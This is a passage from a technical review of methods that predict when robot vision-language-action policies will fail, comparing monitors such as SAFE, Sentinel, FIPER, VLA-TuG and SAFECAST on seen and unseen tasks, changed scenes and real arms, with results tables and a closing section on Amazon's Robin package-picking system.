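Most of the simulated tests used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks, with 50 runs of each. The researchers picked three tasks at random as the unseen tasks and kept all their runs for testing. They used 60% of the runs of the other seven tasks for training and the rest for testing, so the results on seen tasks also come from runs the monitor was not trained on. On SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real robot set-ups, they held out one of four tasks for each of two robots. They repeated each test with three random splits.

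LIBERO stops a run as soon as the task succeeds but lets failed runs continue until the time limit. A monitor could therefore separate successes from failures perfectly using only the length of the run. To prevent this, the researchers cut all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one before calculating the AUROC.

They compared SAFE-MLP with several simpler scores, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of features lies from a group's average, relative to the group's normal variation. A difference of 0.3 is large for a feature that usually varies by 0.1 but negligible for one that usually varies by 2. The score is the distance from successful runs minus the distance from failed runs. Because it also uses labelled failures, it isn't a pure novelty score.

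The table shows AUROC.

| VLA and test | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | Mahalanobis, seen | Mahalanobis, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.620 | 0.589 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.936 | 0.838 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.771 | 0.743 |
| π0 (another version), SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.884 | 0.528 |
| Average of the four simulated tests | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.675 |
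| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.755 | 0.539 |

On average, SAFE-MLP's score dropped about three points on unseen simulated tasks, while the Mahalanobis score dropped 13. But much of that difference comes from SimplerEnv, where the Mahalanobis score had a standard deviation of 0.32 between splits. On the three LIBERO tests alone, SAFE-MLP averaged 0.757 on unseen tasks and the Mahalanobis score averaged 0.723, though the Mahalanobis score did better on two of the three. SAFE-MLP's drop was zero with OpenVLA and almost ten points with π0-FAST.

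The VLAs' own confidence predicted failure poorly. Two of the VLAs choose their movements from a list of options and give each option a probability. Scores based on these probabilities averaged between 0.54 and 0.62 on unseen tasks, not much better than guessing, so a VLA can evidently give a high probability to a movement that won't work.

The real-robot test used 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a marker in a cup and unfolding a cloth. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task and held out three tasks in each of five splits. SAFE-MLP's score fell from 0.868 on seen tasks to 0.642 on unseen ones, so it lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. It still did better than every alternative, the best of which scored 0.603. The researchers suggest that failures on these more varied tasks have less in common.

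The equal numbers of successes and failures in the real-robot data may also matter. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE-MLP predicted 40% of the failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved. These predictions were presumably based on the task or the starting scene. Such predictions can raise the AUROC in simulation, where the VLA fails some tasks much more often than others. On the real robot, identifying the hard tasks would not help, because every task had as many successes as failures.

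Even the real-robot result comes from a mild test of novelty. The unseen tasks used the same arm and laboratory set-up as the seen ones. Two of the 13 tasks were putting a lid on a pot and taking it off, so a monitor could train on one and be tested on the other as "unseen". In the LIBERO tests, the VLAs had trained on the benchmark, so the held-out tasks were new to the monitor but probably not to the VLA. A new kitchen, a different arm or an object that behaves unlike any in the records would be a harder test.

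### When unfamiliar does not mean failing

FAIL-Detect, the method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, is a success-only monitor trained on runs of policies that each performed a single task. *SAFE* reports that two novelty scores did best in that study, ahead of measures of jerky or inconsistent movement. LogpZO uses a generative network to estimate how probable the robot's current observations would be in a successful run. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first's outputs on successful runs. The second network's error is larger on inputs unlike those it trained on, so the error serves as a novelty score.

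FAIL-Detect's LogpZO and RND did not do well when SAFE retrained them on several tasks at once. On unseen real-robot tasks, LogpZO reached an AUROC of 0.522 and RND 0.458, close to guessing. In simulation, they averaged 0.710 and 0.660. SAFE had adapted both methods to use VLA features and labelled failures, so these figures don't measure FAIL-Detect in its original form. They do show that its best scores don't automatically carry over to new tasks.

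Experiments by Agia show more directly why a novelty score can go wrong. Two simulated mobile robots had to close a box together. When the box had a size or shape outside the range of the demonstrations, the robots still succeeded 41% of the time. A novelty score that compared the policy's image features with those from earlier successful runs raised a false alarm in all of these successes. In familiar conditions, where the robots succeeded 91% of the time, the same score caught only 25% of the failures, though this figure is rough because there were few failures.

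Novelty does predict failure when the policy performs badly in unfamiliar situations. This is why a similar score worked well in another of Agia's simulated tasks, pushing a T-shaped block. An operator can't know in advance whether a robot's policy will perform well or badly when it meets something new.

Agia's own monitor, Sentinel, checks the policy's plans instead. The policy replans before finishing its last plan, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel samples many plans each time and measures how much the overlapping parts differ. If the plans keep switching between going left and going right around an obstacle, these differences add up and trigger an alarm. On the oddly sized boxes, this check caught 99% of the failures and let 93% of the successes pass.

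A robot can also fail while sticking to one plan, for instance by putting an object in the wrong place. In simulated tests dominated by such failures, the plan check caught only 44% of them. Sentinel therefore also shows a video of the run to a vision-language model and asks whether the robot is making progress. The two checks together caught 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms. GPT-4o took about 14 seconds to answer, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but not for one about to hit something. On a real robot pushing a chair, the two checks together caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. In all these tests, Sentinel set its threshold using successful runs of the same task.

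### Two warning signs or one

Römer and colleagues designed their monitor, FIPER, to distinguish failures from successes in unfamiliar situations, so it requires two warning signs, unusual observations and uncertain movements. FIPER measures how unusual an observation is by applying RND to the policy's image features. It adds up the scores over a short window because a policy can often recover from one strange image but rarely from a long series of them.

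FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling a batch of movements and estimating their entropy rather than their variance. Suppose half of the sampled movements pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left and half pass it 10 cm to the right. The policy has two clear plans, but the standard deviation is 10 cm. If the movements were spread evenly between those two points, many would hit the obstacle, yet the standard deviation would be only 5.8 cm. With the movements sorted into 20 equal bins, the entropy is 0.69 for the two clear plans and 3.0 for the even spread, so entropy, unlike standard deviation, is higher in the case where the policy is more uncertain.

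Under this rule, a robot that closes an oddly sized box with consistent plans shouldn't set off an alarm. However, the rule doesn't help with failures in familiar scenes, because FIPER raises no alarm when the observations look ordinary, no matter how uncertain the policy is.

Römer and colleagues report that FIPER was more accurate and faster than earlier methods. Their tests changed the conditions but not the task, so the results don't show how well FIPER would work on a new task.

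*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) instead raises an alarm if either of two scores is too high, rather than requiring both to be. Suppose each score catches 80% of failures and flags 20% of successes, and their errors are independent. Requiring both catches 64% of failures and flags 4% of successes, while requiring only one catches 96% and flags 36%.

One of VLA-FAIL's scores is the Mahalanobis distance between the VLA's current last-layer features and those from its fine-tuning data. The VLAs in these tests produce a movement by refining random noise, so their features change between calculations even when the image is the same. VLA-FAIL uses the same noise every time to remove this variation. Unlike the Mahalanobis score in the SAFE tests, this score requires no examples of failure.

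The other score measures disagreement between overlapping plans, much like Sentinel's, but needs only one plan at a time. It divides the disagreement by the speed of the movement, since a mismatch of 1 cm matters more when the robot is slowly fitting a part than when it is crossing the table. The monitor then smooths the result:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × current disagreement

A single change of plan therefore has little effect, while repeated changes build up.

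Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs for each policy. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are correct as a monitor catches more of the failures. On a task with blocks, using π0.5, plan disagreement alone scored 0.95, feature distance alone 0.73 and the combination 0.81. On a drawer task with X-VLA, a smaller model, they scored 0.83, 0.90 and 0.91 respectively. The combination wasn't always the best, but it avoided the worst results of either score. It scored only 0.63 on a task with cups, using π0.5.

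The researchers had fine-tuned the VLAs for the tasks they tested. On a task outside the fine-tuning data, the features might be unusual throughout. The distance score would then raise an alarm in every run, as Agia's novelty score did with the boxes.

### Finding where a failure begins

Long runs are also a problem for monitors trained on failures, because a single label covers the whole run. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly but drops it beside the bowl, SAFE-LSTM counts the grasp as a failure too. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the failure within a run from its outcome alone.

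Their network gives each step a score between 0 and 1. One part of the loss compares a failed run with a successful one:

L₁ = max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)

The margin m sets how far the failed run's peak score should exceed the successful run's. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the successful run peaks at 0.4, perhaps because the robot hesitated. The failed run must then contain at least one score of 0.9 or higher for the loss to be zero. That score can occur anywhere in the run, so the good steps can keep low scores.

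The other part of the loss finds the step where the score rises most sharply in the failed run and treats it as the start of the failure. It then pushes the average score from that step onward above the average of the earlier steps. If the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, the fourth step is treated as the start of the failure. The average is about 0.13 before that step and 0.75 from then on.

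Alone, this second part reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.58 with OpenVLA and 0.60 with π0, because the sharpest rise means little until the network has partly learned to recognize failure. The first part alone reached 0.83 and 0.86, and the two together reached 0.84 and 0.89. Giving every step the outcome of its run instead, with otherwise identical settings, lowered balanced accuracy by about 19 points for both VLAs.

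On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 0.834 with OpenVLA, compared with 0.775 for SAFE-MLP. With π0 it reached 0.892, compared with 0.801. On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.856 on seen tasks to 0.713 on unseen ones, so localising the failure doesn't stop accuracy from dropping on new tasks.

Park and colleagues also used a real arm. In tests with cubes, SAFE-MLP's score fell from 0.992 on seen tasks to 0.797 on unseen ones, while Hide-and-Seek's fell from 0.966 to 0.914. However, SAFE-MLP did better on unseen kitchen tasks (0.878) than on seen ones (0.784). LogpZO, which had failed in SAFE's real-robot test, reached 0.837 on the same unseen kitchen tasks. There were only a few held-out tasks, so some of the difference between seen and unseen results reflects how easy those particular tasks are to monitor.

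In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) took nearly the opposite view of which steps to learn from. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, also reads a VLA's internal features. If a robot fails at step 30 of 50, they label steps 1 to 30 as failure and discard the rest. They argue that training on the later steps only teaches a network to recognise a failure that has already happened. On a simulated benchmark, other ways of labelling the steps gave fewer early warnings.

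The two findings are compatible because the tests count different alarms. Park and colleagues count an alarm at any point in a failed run, so detecting a carrot that is already on the floor counts. Podolinsky and colleagues count only alarms raised at or before the moment of failure. To stop the robot before it drops the carrot, a monitor has to detect warning signs in steps that seem good. But if the failure was simply bad luck at the end, those steps are mislabelled.

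Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini, a vision-language model, to identify when each failure occurred from video. This costs about one cent per failed run, but *FailBench* showed that such models often misjudge recordings. Because Gemini supplied the failure times for both training and testing, the test can't reveal errors that Gemini makes consistently.

### New tasks, new combinations and new skills

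Podolinsky and colleagues also varied how novel the test tasks were, using 218 simulated tasks. In the mildest test, they held out individual tasks. In another, they held out combinations of features, such as a skill, an object type and a target position, though each feature still occurred in training. In the hardest, they held out an entire skill, such as pushing buttons or stacking, and repeated this for eight skills.

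Their measure is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect monitor scores 100, and one that guesses scores about 20, not 50. Guessing catches failures at the same rate as it raises false alarms, and that rate averages 20% over this range. Each cell gives the score on seen tasks, then on unseen ones.

| Held-out material | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Mahalanobis |
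|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 67.9 → 40.2 | 64.6 → 40.4 | 59.3 → 42.3 | 69.6 → 30.6 |
| New combinations | 67.0 → 47.0 | 64.7 → 41.2 | 53.7 → 46.2 | 64.4 → 22.3 |
| New skills | 67.8 → 39.0 | 62.5 → 30.1 | 56.8 → 23.5 | 71.2 → 15.9 |
| New tasks, real robot | 47.6 → 25.8 | 44.5 → 25.1 | 40.1 → 20.2 | 43.0 → 19.6 |

All four methods did much worse on unseen tasks, even in the mildest test. In the new-skill test, the Mahalanobis score did best of the four on seen tasks but worst on unseen ones, where it was no better than guessing. Good performance on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will work on a new skill.

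VLA-TuG's clearest advantage is on new skills. Its headline 30% improvement is over SAFE-LSTM and amounts to nine points. SAFE-MLP was slightly ahead of VLA-TuG on new tasks and less than a point behind it on new combinations. In the real-robot tests, which held out one of eight tasks at a time, no method did much better than guessing on the unseen task.

The next table compares the main methods. Figures are comparable only between rows with the same letter, which share a test and a measure. In the last two columns, "familiar" means new runs of tasks used in training.

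| Group | Method | Training data | Held-out material | Measure | Familiar | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SAFE-MLP | successes and failures | simulated tasks | AUROC | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| A | LogpZO from FAIL-Detect, adapted | successes and failures | simulated tasks | AUROC | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| B | SAFE-MLP | successes and failures | 3 of 13 real tasks | AUROC | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| C | Hide-and-Seek | successes and failures | LIBERO-10 tasks, OpenVLA | balanced accuracy | 0.852 | 0.834 |
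| C | SAFE-MLP | successes and failures | LIBERO-10 tasks, OpenVLA | balanced accuracy | 0.823 | 0.775 |
| C | FIPER's entropy score alone | successes | LIBERO-10 tasks, OpenVLA | balanced accuracy | 0.607 | 0.604 |
| D | VLA-TuG | successes and failures, with failure times | whole skills | failures caught in time, out of 100 | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| D | SAFE-LSTM | successes and failures | whole skills | failures caught in time, out of 100 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
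| E | FIPER | successes | no new task; changed conditions | failures caught / false alarms | – | 91% / 35% |
| F | VLA-FAIL | demonstrations and successes | no new task | precision-recall area, blocks, π0.5 | 0.81 | – |
| G | Sentinel | successes | no new task; chair in new positions | failures caught / false alarms | – | 10 of 10 / 1 of 10 |

The entropy score in group C performs almost the same on seen and unseen tasks, but it is weak on both. It is one of the two parts of FIPER's rule, so this result doesn't show how well the full rule would perform.

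### Alarm thresholds on unseen tasks

SAFE set its alarm threshold on successful runs of tasks seen in training, then applied that threshold to unseen tasks. The false-alarm rate stayed close to its target in two of the five test settings and exceeded it in the other three.

Podolinsky and colleagues used a stricter procedure, Learn-then-Test. Engineers choose two targets, for example at most 20% false alarms and at least half of the failures caught in time. For each possible threshold, the program calculates how likely the results on the calibration runs would be if the threshold missed one of the targets. It accepts the threshold only if those results would be very unlikely. If no threshold passes, the program doesn't return one.

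The researchers tested this on 14 splits of the simulated tasks. On new runs of seen tasks, the monitor met both targets in every split for which the program accepted a threshold. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40–86% of those splits, depending on the target's level, and the target for catching failures in 57–90%. With ordinary conformal thresholds, it met the false-alarm target in at most 21% of splits.

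That comparison makes Learn-then-Test look somewhat better than it is. For most target levels, it provided no threshold for 4 to 7 of the 14 splits, possibly the hardest ones, while the conformal method always provided one. Learn-then-Test also accepts a threshold only if the calibration runs meet the targets by a margin, which probably offsets part of the shift to new tasks. But it decides using only runs of seen tasks, so it can accept a threshold that will fail on the next task without any sign of this beforehand.

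## Tests under changed scenes, instructions and policies

Conditions can change even when a robot's task stays the same. Someone may bump the camera, the lighting may change, a user may reword the instruction, or engineers may install a new version of the policy. Researchers have deliberately made such changes after training a monitor, both to measure how much worse it performs and to test whether broader training or continued learning helps.

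### What small changes do to the policy

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the simulated LIBERO tasks in seven ways. They moved the camera, started the arm in a different pose, rewrote the instruction, altered the lighting, replaced the textures of the table and background, added noise or blur to the images, and added or moved objects. They tested ten VLAs with one kind of change at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of these models. OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist, and the last row shows a version without it.

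| VLA | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |

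Newer policies succeed more often under changed conditions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the VLA ABot-M0 succeeded in 80% of the 10,030 changed versions of the tasks, but in only 66% of those with a moved camera and 61% of those with a different starting pose. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) had a 96% success rate from different starting poses, but only 61% with a moved camera.

Some VLAs seemed to tolerate rewritten instructions fairly well, apparently because instructions had little effect on their actions. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one set of tasks. When they changed the instruction to request the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. A novelty score or a plan check could easily miss this kind of failure, because the scene is familiar and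 the robot may stick to one plan.

### Wrong ranking or wrong threshold

A change in conditions can upset a monitor's ranking, so that failures no longer score above successes, or it can shift all the scores and leave the ranking intact, so that only the alarm threshold is wrong. As an example with made-up scores, suppose a monitor raises an alarm above 0.5, and in each condition it scores two runs that succeed and two that fail.

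| Condition | Success | Success | Failure | Failure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Dim light | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Moved camera | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

In dim light, the monitor raises an alarm in all four runs. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the two false alarms and still catches both failures, because both failures still score higher than both successes. With the moved camera, the monitor misses one failure and raises one false alarm. No threshold separates the failures from the successes here, because one of the successes has the highest score. A threshold of 0.35 would catch both failures but keep the false alarm, and a threshold of 0.85 would remove the false alarm but miss both failures.

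Conformal methods, including those that adjust the threshold after each run, can therefore correct only the threshold. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank successes above failures, so it stays at 1 in the dim light. The unseen tasks in the tests by Podolinsky and colleagues worsened the ranking and also made the threshold wrong.

Stopping the robot whenever conditions change would cause many false alarms, as Agia's novelty score did with the oddly sized boxes. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA 1,400 times under the seven kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus, with their own settings, and OpenVLA succeeded 751 times. Even a detector that correctly flagged every change would therefore have raised false alarms in more than half of these runs.

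Their own system first detects from the opening image and instruction whether anything has changed and, if so, what kind of change it is. It then estimates the risk of failure from the kind of change, the robot's movements so far and a running average of the VLA's internal features. After 60 movements, this estimate had an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks held out of training, compared with 0.79 without the internal features. But all seven kinds of change appeared in the training data, so the test doesn't show how well the system would handle a new kind. The system also estimates zero risk whenever it classifies the scene as unchanged, which it did wrongly in 39% of the runs with a changed layout.

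### Reading OpenVLA when something blocks its view

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested whether a monitor trained on one kind of visual change works on another. They had OpenVLA attempt each of five LIBERO-10 tasks 20 times per condition, changing only the images it received. A black rectangle over part of the image cut OpenVLA's successes from 57 in 100 runs to 17.

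Their monitor is a linear probe, a logistic regression on the activations of one layer of OpenVLA at each step. They trained it on runs with the black rectangle to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure. They used simple rules to set the time of failure, for instance when a held object fell or the robot made almost no progress for 25 steps. If no rule applied, they used the end of the run.

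In failed runs with the rectangle, the best probe ranked the last 15 steps before the failure above earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. Probes on two other layers reached 0.952 and 0.801. A comparison score, based on how much OpenVLA's movements varied under slight image shifts, did no better than guessing (0.496).

The probe's AUROC of 0.972 is for an easier task than the AUROCs of most other monitors. It compares moments within failed runs, so it doesn't measure how well the probe tells a failing run from a successful one. The training and test runs also had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may partly detect how far the run has progressed. Progress alone would help the probe whenever the recorded time of failure was simply the end of the run.

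Without retraining, the probe scored 0.689 on failed runs in which the image jittered as if the camera were shaking. This was still better than guessing, so the probe hadn't just learned to recognise a black rectangle. But it had lost most of its advantage over guessing, and a new threshold wouldn't restore it, because the probe had become worse at ranking. A third change, to the colours, produced no failures in 100 runs, so the researchers couldn't test the probe on it. That result is odd, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images.

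The probe's threshold also led to frequent warnings, even on unaltered images. Mahato and Ren set it at the 95th percentile of the scores in runs with those images, and started a warning when two consecutive steps exceeded it. The best probe averaged 3.32 warnings per run on the same images. Each warning lasted three steps, and warnings covered 2.63% of all steps, which implies runs of about 380 steps. On average, 5% of the steps in these runs, or about 19 per run, must exceed the threshold whatever the robot does, which makes frequent warnings likely. Some of the warnings may have been justified, because many of these runs failed too, but an operator would still have to respond about three times per run.

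### Training on deliberately changed runs

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor on several kinds of change, whereas the probe had learned from only one. *SAFECAST* kept SAFE's method and changed only the data.

In simulation, the researchers placed extra objects in the scene without blocking the robot's path, and had a chatbot reword each instruction in three ways. "Pick up the black bowl" might become "Grab the black bowl". The VLA attempted the task again under these conditions, and the researchers recorded whether it succeeded. They discarded training runs whose movements closely resembled those of runs they already had. On a real arm, they also used cluttered backgrounds, some new objects, and combinations of visual changes and new wording. SAFECAST adds these runs both to the data that trains the monitor and to the data that sets its threshold.

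The researchers tested the monitors on 2,406 LIBERO-Plus runs for each of two VLAs, and on a real arm with new objects and tasks, clutter, and different lighting and starting poses. The F1 scores below are averages over nine alarm thresholds. "Area" means ROC-AUC.

| VLA and test | Always "failure", F1 | SAFE, F1 | SAFECAST, F1 | SAFE, area | SAFECAST, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
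| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, real | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

SAFECAST did better than SAFE in every row. The areas cover only the thresholds that the researchers tested, whereas an ordinary AUROC covers every possible threshold, from one that never raises an alarm to one that always does. A value below 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a monitor ranks runs worse than guessing would. If the tested thresholds gave false-alarm rates between 10% and 60%, for example, even a perfect monitor could score no more than 0.5.

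The areas therefore reflect damage to both the ranking and the threshold, without separating the two. When Rajaprakash and colleagues added the changed runs only to the data used to set the threshold, the failure scores stayed the same, but the area for simulated π0 rose from 0.33 to 0.44, nearly as much as with the full method. A new threshold band can improve the order in which runs set off alarms, because its height varies over time. It can also raise the area just by spreading the tested thresholds over a wider range of false-alarm rates.

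The F1 scores are easier to interpret, and for π0 on the real arm they are poor. A monitor that always predicts failure gets 0.73, well above SAFE's 0.41 and SAFECAST's 0.54. Averaging over nine thresholds doesn't explain the gap, since SAFECAST's F1 was at most 0.67 at any threshold tested. The comparison shows that the trained monitors missed a large share of the failures, although a monitor that stops every run would be of no practical use. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST did beat the monitor that always predicts failure, by four points.

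The extra runs may also have produced part of SAFECAST's gain simply by supplying more failures, whatever caused them. For π0 in simulation, the original training data had 436 successes and only 16 failures, whereas 36% of the test runs failed. The changed runs added 15 failures, almost doubling the number.

The researchers also tried coloured and marble tabletops, three kinds of lighting, instructions in the passive voice, and instructions such as "do not place it anywhere except on the plate". Adding all of these generally gave worse results than adding only the extra objects and reworded instructions, although the area for π0 improved. This may be partly because they kept the amount of training fixed, so each kind of run had less influence as the collection grew.

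In another variation, the researchers told the robot to put the bowl anywhere except on the plate. π0's success rate dropped from over 90% to around 50%. They suspect it sometimes misses the negation and repeats the movement it learned. Training the monitor on these runs didn't generally improve it either.

### Learning from each outcome

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, let a monitor keep learning while the robot works. A small network, trained beforehand, turns the VLA's internal features into 130 numbers z, and its last layer multiplies these by weights θ and adds them up to give the failure score. After each run, the method leaves the rest of the network alone and refits only θ, choosing the values that minimise

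Σₖ ρ^(age of run k) · average of (yₖ − θ·z)² over run k + a‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here yₖ is 1 if run k failed and 0 if it succeeded, and the average covers all the decisions in that run. The discount ρ, set to 0.999, gives older runs slightly less weight. The last term pulls the weights towards their original values θ₀, so that a few unusual outcomes can't change the monitor much. (The full formula has one more small term for stability.)

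As a made-up example, suppose z is a single number that equals 1 whenever a cable is caught on the gripper, its original weight is 0.2, a is 10, and every run with a caught cable fails. Without the discount, the weight after n such runs is (n + 10 × 0.2) / (n + 10), which is 0.47 after five failures and 0.80 after thirty.

The monitor adjusts its alarm threshold using a version of adaptive conformal inference, but only after successful runs. In one set of tests, the researchers adjusted it after every run instead. Correct alarms then counted as errors and raised the threshold, and the monitor caught 29% of the failures rather than 94%.

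They first tested the method in simulation with SmolVLA, a small VLA. After 200 runs in normal conditions, they changed the conditions every 60 runs without signalling the change to the monitor. The changes included dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera and worn gripper fingers. They calculated AUROC only between runs of the same task, so a monitor could not raise its score just by identifying difficult tasks, and they left out the first 20 runs after each change. "Frozen" is the same monitor without updates, and "novelty" is a Mahalanobis distance from successful runs.

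| Test | Frozen | Updated | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.663 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.796 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new seeds | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, the researchers' own version of SmolVLA | 0.663 | 0.656 | 0.629 |

Updating raised the AUROC by two to five points in four of the five tests and made no clear difference in the fifth. For LIBERO-10, the main test chosen in advance, the 95% confidence interval for the change just reaches zero. Novelty did best on LIBERO-Goal and worst on LIBERO-10, so an operator couldn't safely rely on it without knowing the tasks.

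The threshold was more reliable than one might expect from the ranking gains. False alarms occurred in 8–9% of successful runs, against a target of 10%. But when the light dimmed and the objects changed colour at the same time, the rate rose to 19–37%.

### A switch of task on real arms

For the real-robot test, Jadhav and colleagues used 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on SO-101 arms. They trained each monitor on ten runs of one task and set its threshold with five more. Then they gave it more runs of that task, followed by runs of a second task, without signaling the change. In a few cases, the policy changed to another version while the task stayed the same.

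On further runs of its own task, the frozen monitor had an average AUROC of 0.62. After the switch, its average fell to 0.536, while the updated monitor reached 0.656. The table shows AUROC after the switch. "Reset" is a new monitor that starts learning at the switch.

| VLA | Runs | Frozen | Reset | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 120 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
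| π0 | 149 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Average of the four | 434 | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

The comparison with the reset is fairer because an operator usually knows when a robot starts a new task. The reset reduces the gain from 12 points to 4. An AUROC of 0.656 also means that a randomly chosen failed run ranks above a randomly chosen successful one only about two times in three.

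The frozen monitor was weak even before the switch, as expected after only ten training runs. With π0, it scored 0.58 both before and after, so the switch did not make it worse, and the updates improved an already poor monitor. Each task also had its own fine-tuned VLA, so a switch changed the policy's weights along with the task, and the frozen monitor received features from a network it had never been trained on. The same problem can arise when a robot's software is updated, but the test can't show how much of the drop came from the new task.

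Updating made the monitor worse when nothing had changed. On the first task, after training, the updated monitor averaged 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen monitor and 0.68 for SAFE-MLP. The researchers attribute this to the small number of outcomes, which added more noise than information.

The real-robot test can't show how often the monitors raise false alarms, because setting a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate takes at least nine successful runs and only five runs in all were set aside for this. The monitors also watched recordings, so an alarm never stopped a robot and every outcome was available. In simulation, hiding the outcomes of about half of the runs with alarms made little difference to the ranking. Wrong labels did more harm. Reversing a fifth of the outcomes lowered the updated monitor's AUROC on the real runs by 0.036, almost a third of its gain over the frozen monitor.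 Even the best vision-language model in *FailBench* made mistakes about a fifth of the time.

### Preparing in advance and learning afterwards

Training on changed runs can help from the first run after a change, which updating can't do. In the ten runs after a switch, the updated monitor on the real arms scored 0.53, the same as the frozen one. It was clearly ahead only later, with 0.71 against 0.51 in runs 21 to 30. It therefore makes sense for engineers to record some runs in advance with changes they can foresee, such as a different lamp or new wording. But they have to guess the right changes, and SAFECAST's results with coloured tabletops and passive sentences suggest that training on every change they can think of isn't a good substitute for choosing well. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that their monitor may do worse under changes outside its training data.

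Learning from outcomes doesn't require anyone to guess. It can also respond to worn gripper fingers, which reweighting old trials can't correct for. In the two simulated tests with slippery fingers, updating raised the AUROC by 0.03 and 0.05. In the two LIBERO-Spatial tests, where wear weakened the arm's movements instead, the AUROC fell by about 0.01.

However, the monitor needs failures to learn from, and every real task in the test had at least seven successes and seven failures. A robot that fails once in 20 runs would typically produce only one failure in the time the updated monitor took to start performing better, so it would probably have to run for much longer before its monitor improved.

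Engineers could combine the two approaches by training on changed runs and then refitting the last layer as outcomes arrive. Jadhav and colleagues tried this refitting on SAFE's network, without SAFECAST's extra data. The refitting raised the AUROC by 0.08 on the real runs, but results in simulation were mixed. A combined monitor could still miss the first failure of an unforeseen kind, because it learns from that failure only after the run ends.

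## Evidence from robots at work

Jadhav and colleagues tested their updated monitor on 434 recorded runs from real arms. Amazon's Robin robots, which sort packages in its warehouses, together make that many picks in less than ten seconds at their busiest. With so many records, engineers can measure differences far too small to detect in a laboratory. But these robots are there to move packages, so they mostly try actions already predicted to succeed.

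### How Robin chooses a pick

A Robin arm takes packages one at a time from a pile on a conveyor belt and puts each on a small mobile robot. It holds packages with eight suction cups that it can switch on separately. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts whether a pick by one of these arms will succeed. The model was trained on logged picks from hundreds of workcells, and the fleet picked over 200 million packages during the evaluation.

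A pick consists of the point where the tool touches the package, the tool's orientation, and the set of cups to switch on. The system described in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) generates candidate picks by outlining each visible package surface in the camera image, fitting the largest possible ellipse inside the outline, and looking up ready-made picks for an ellipse of that size. These picks put as many cups as possible on the package, as close to its centre as possible. If some fail a quick collision check, the system replaces them with random ones.

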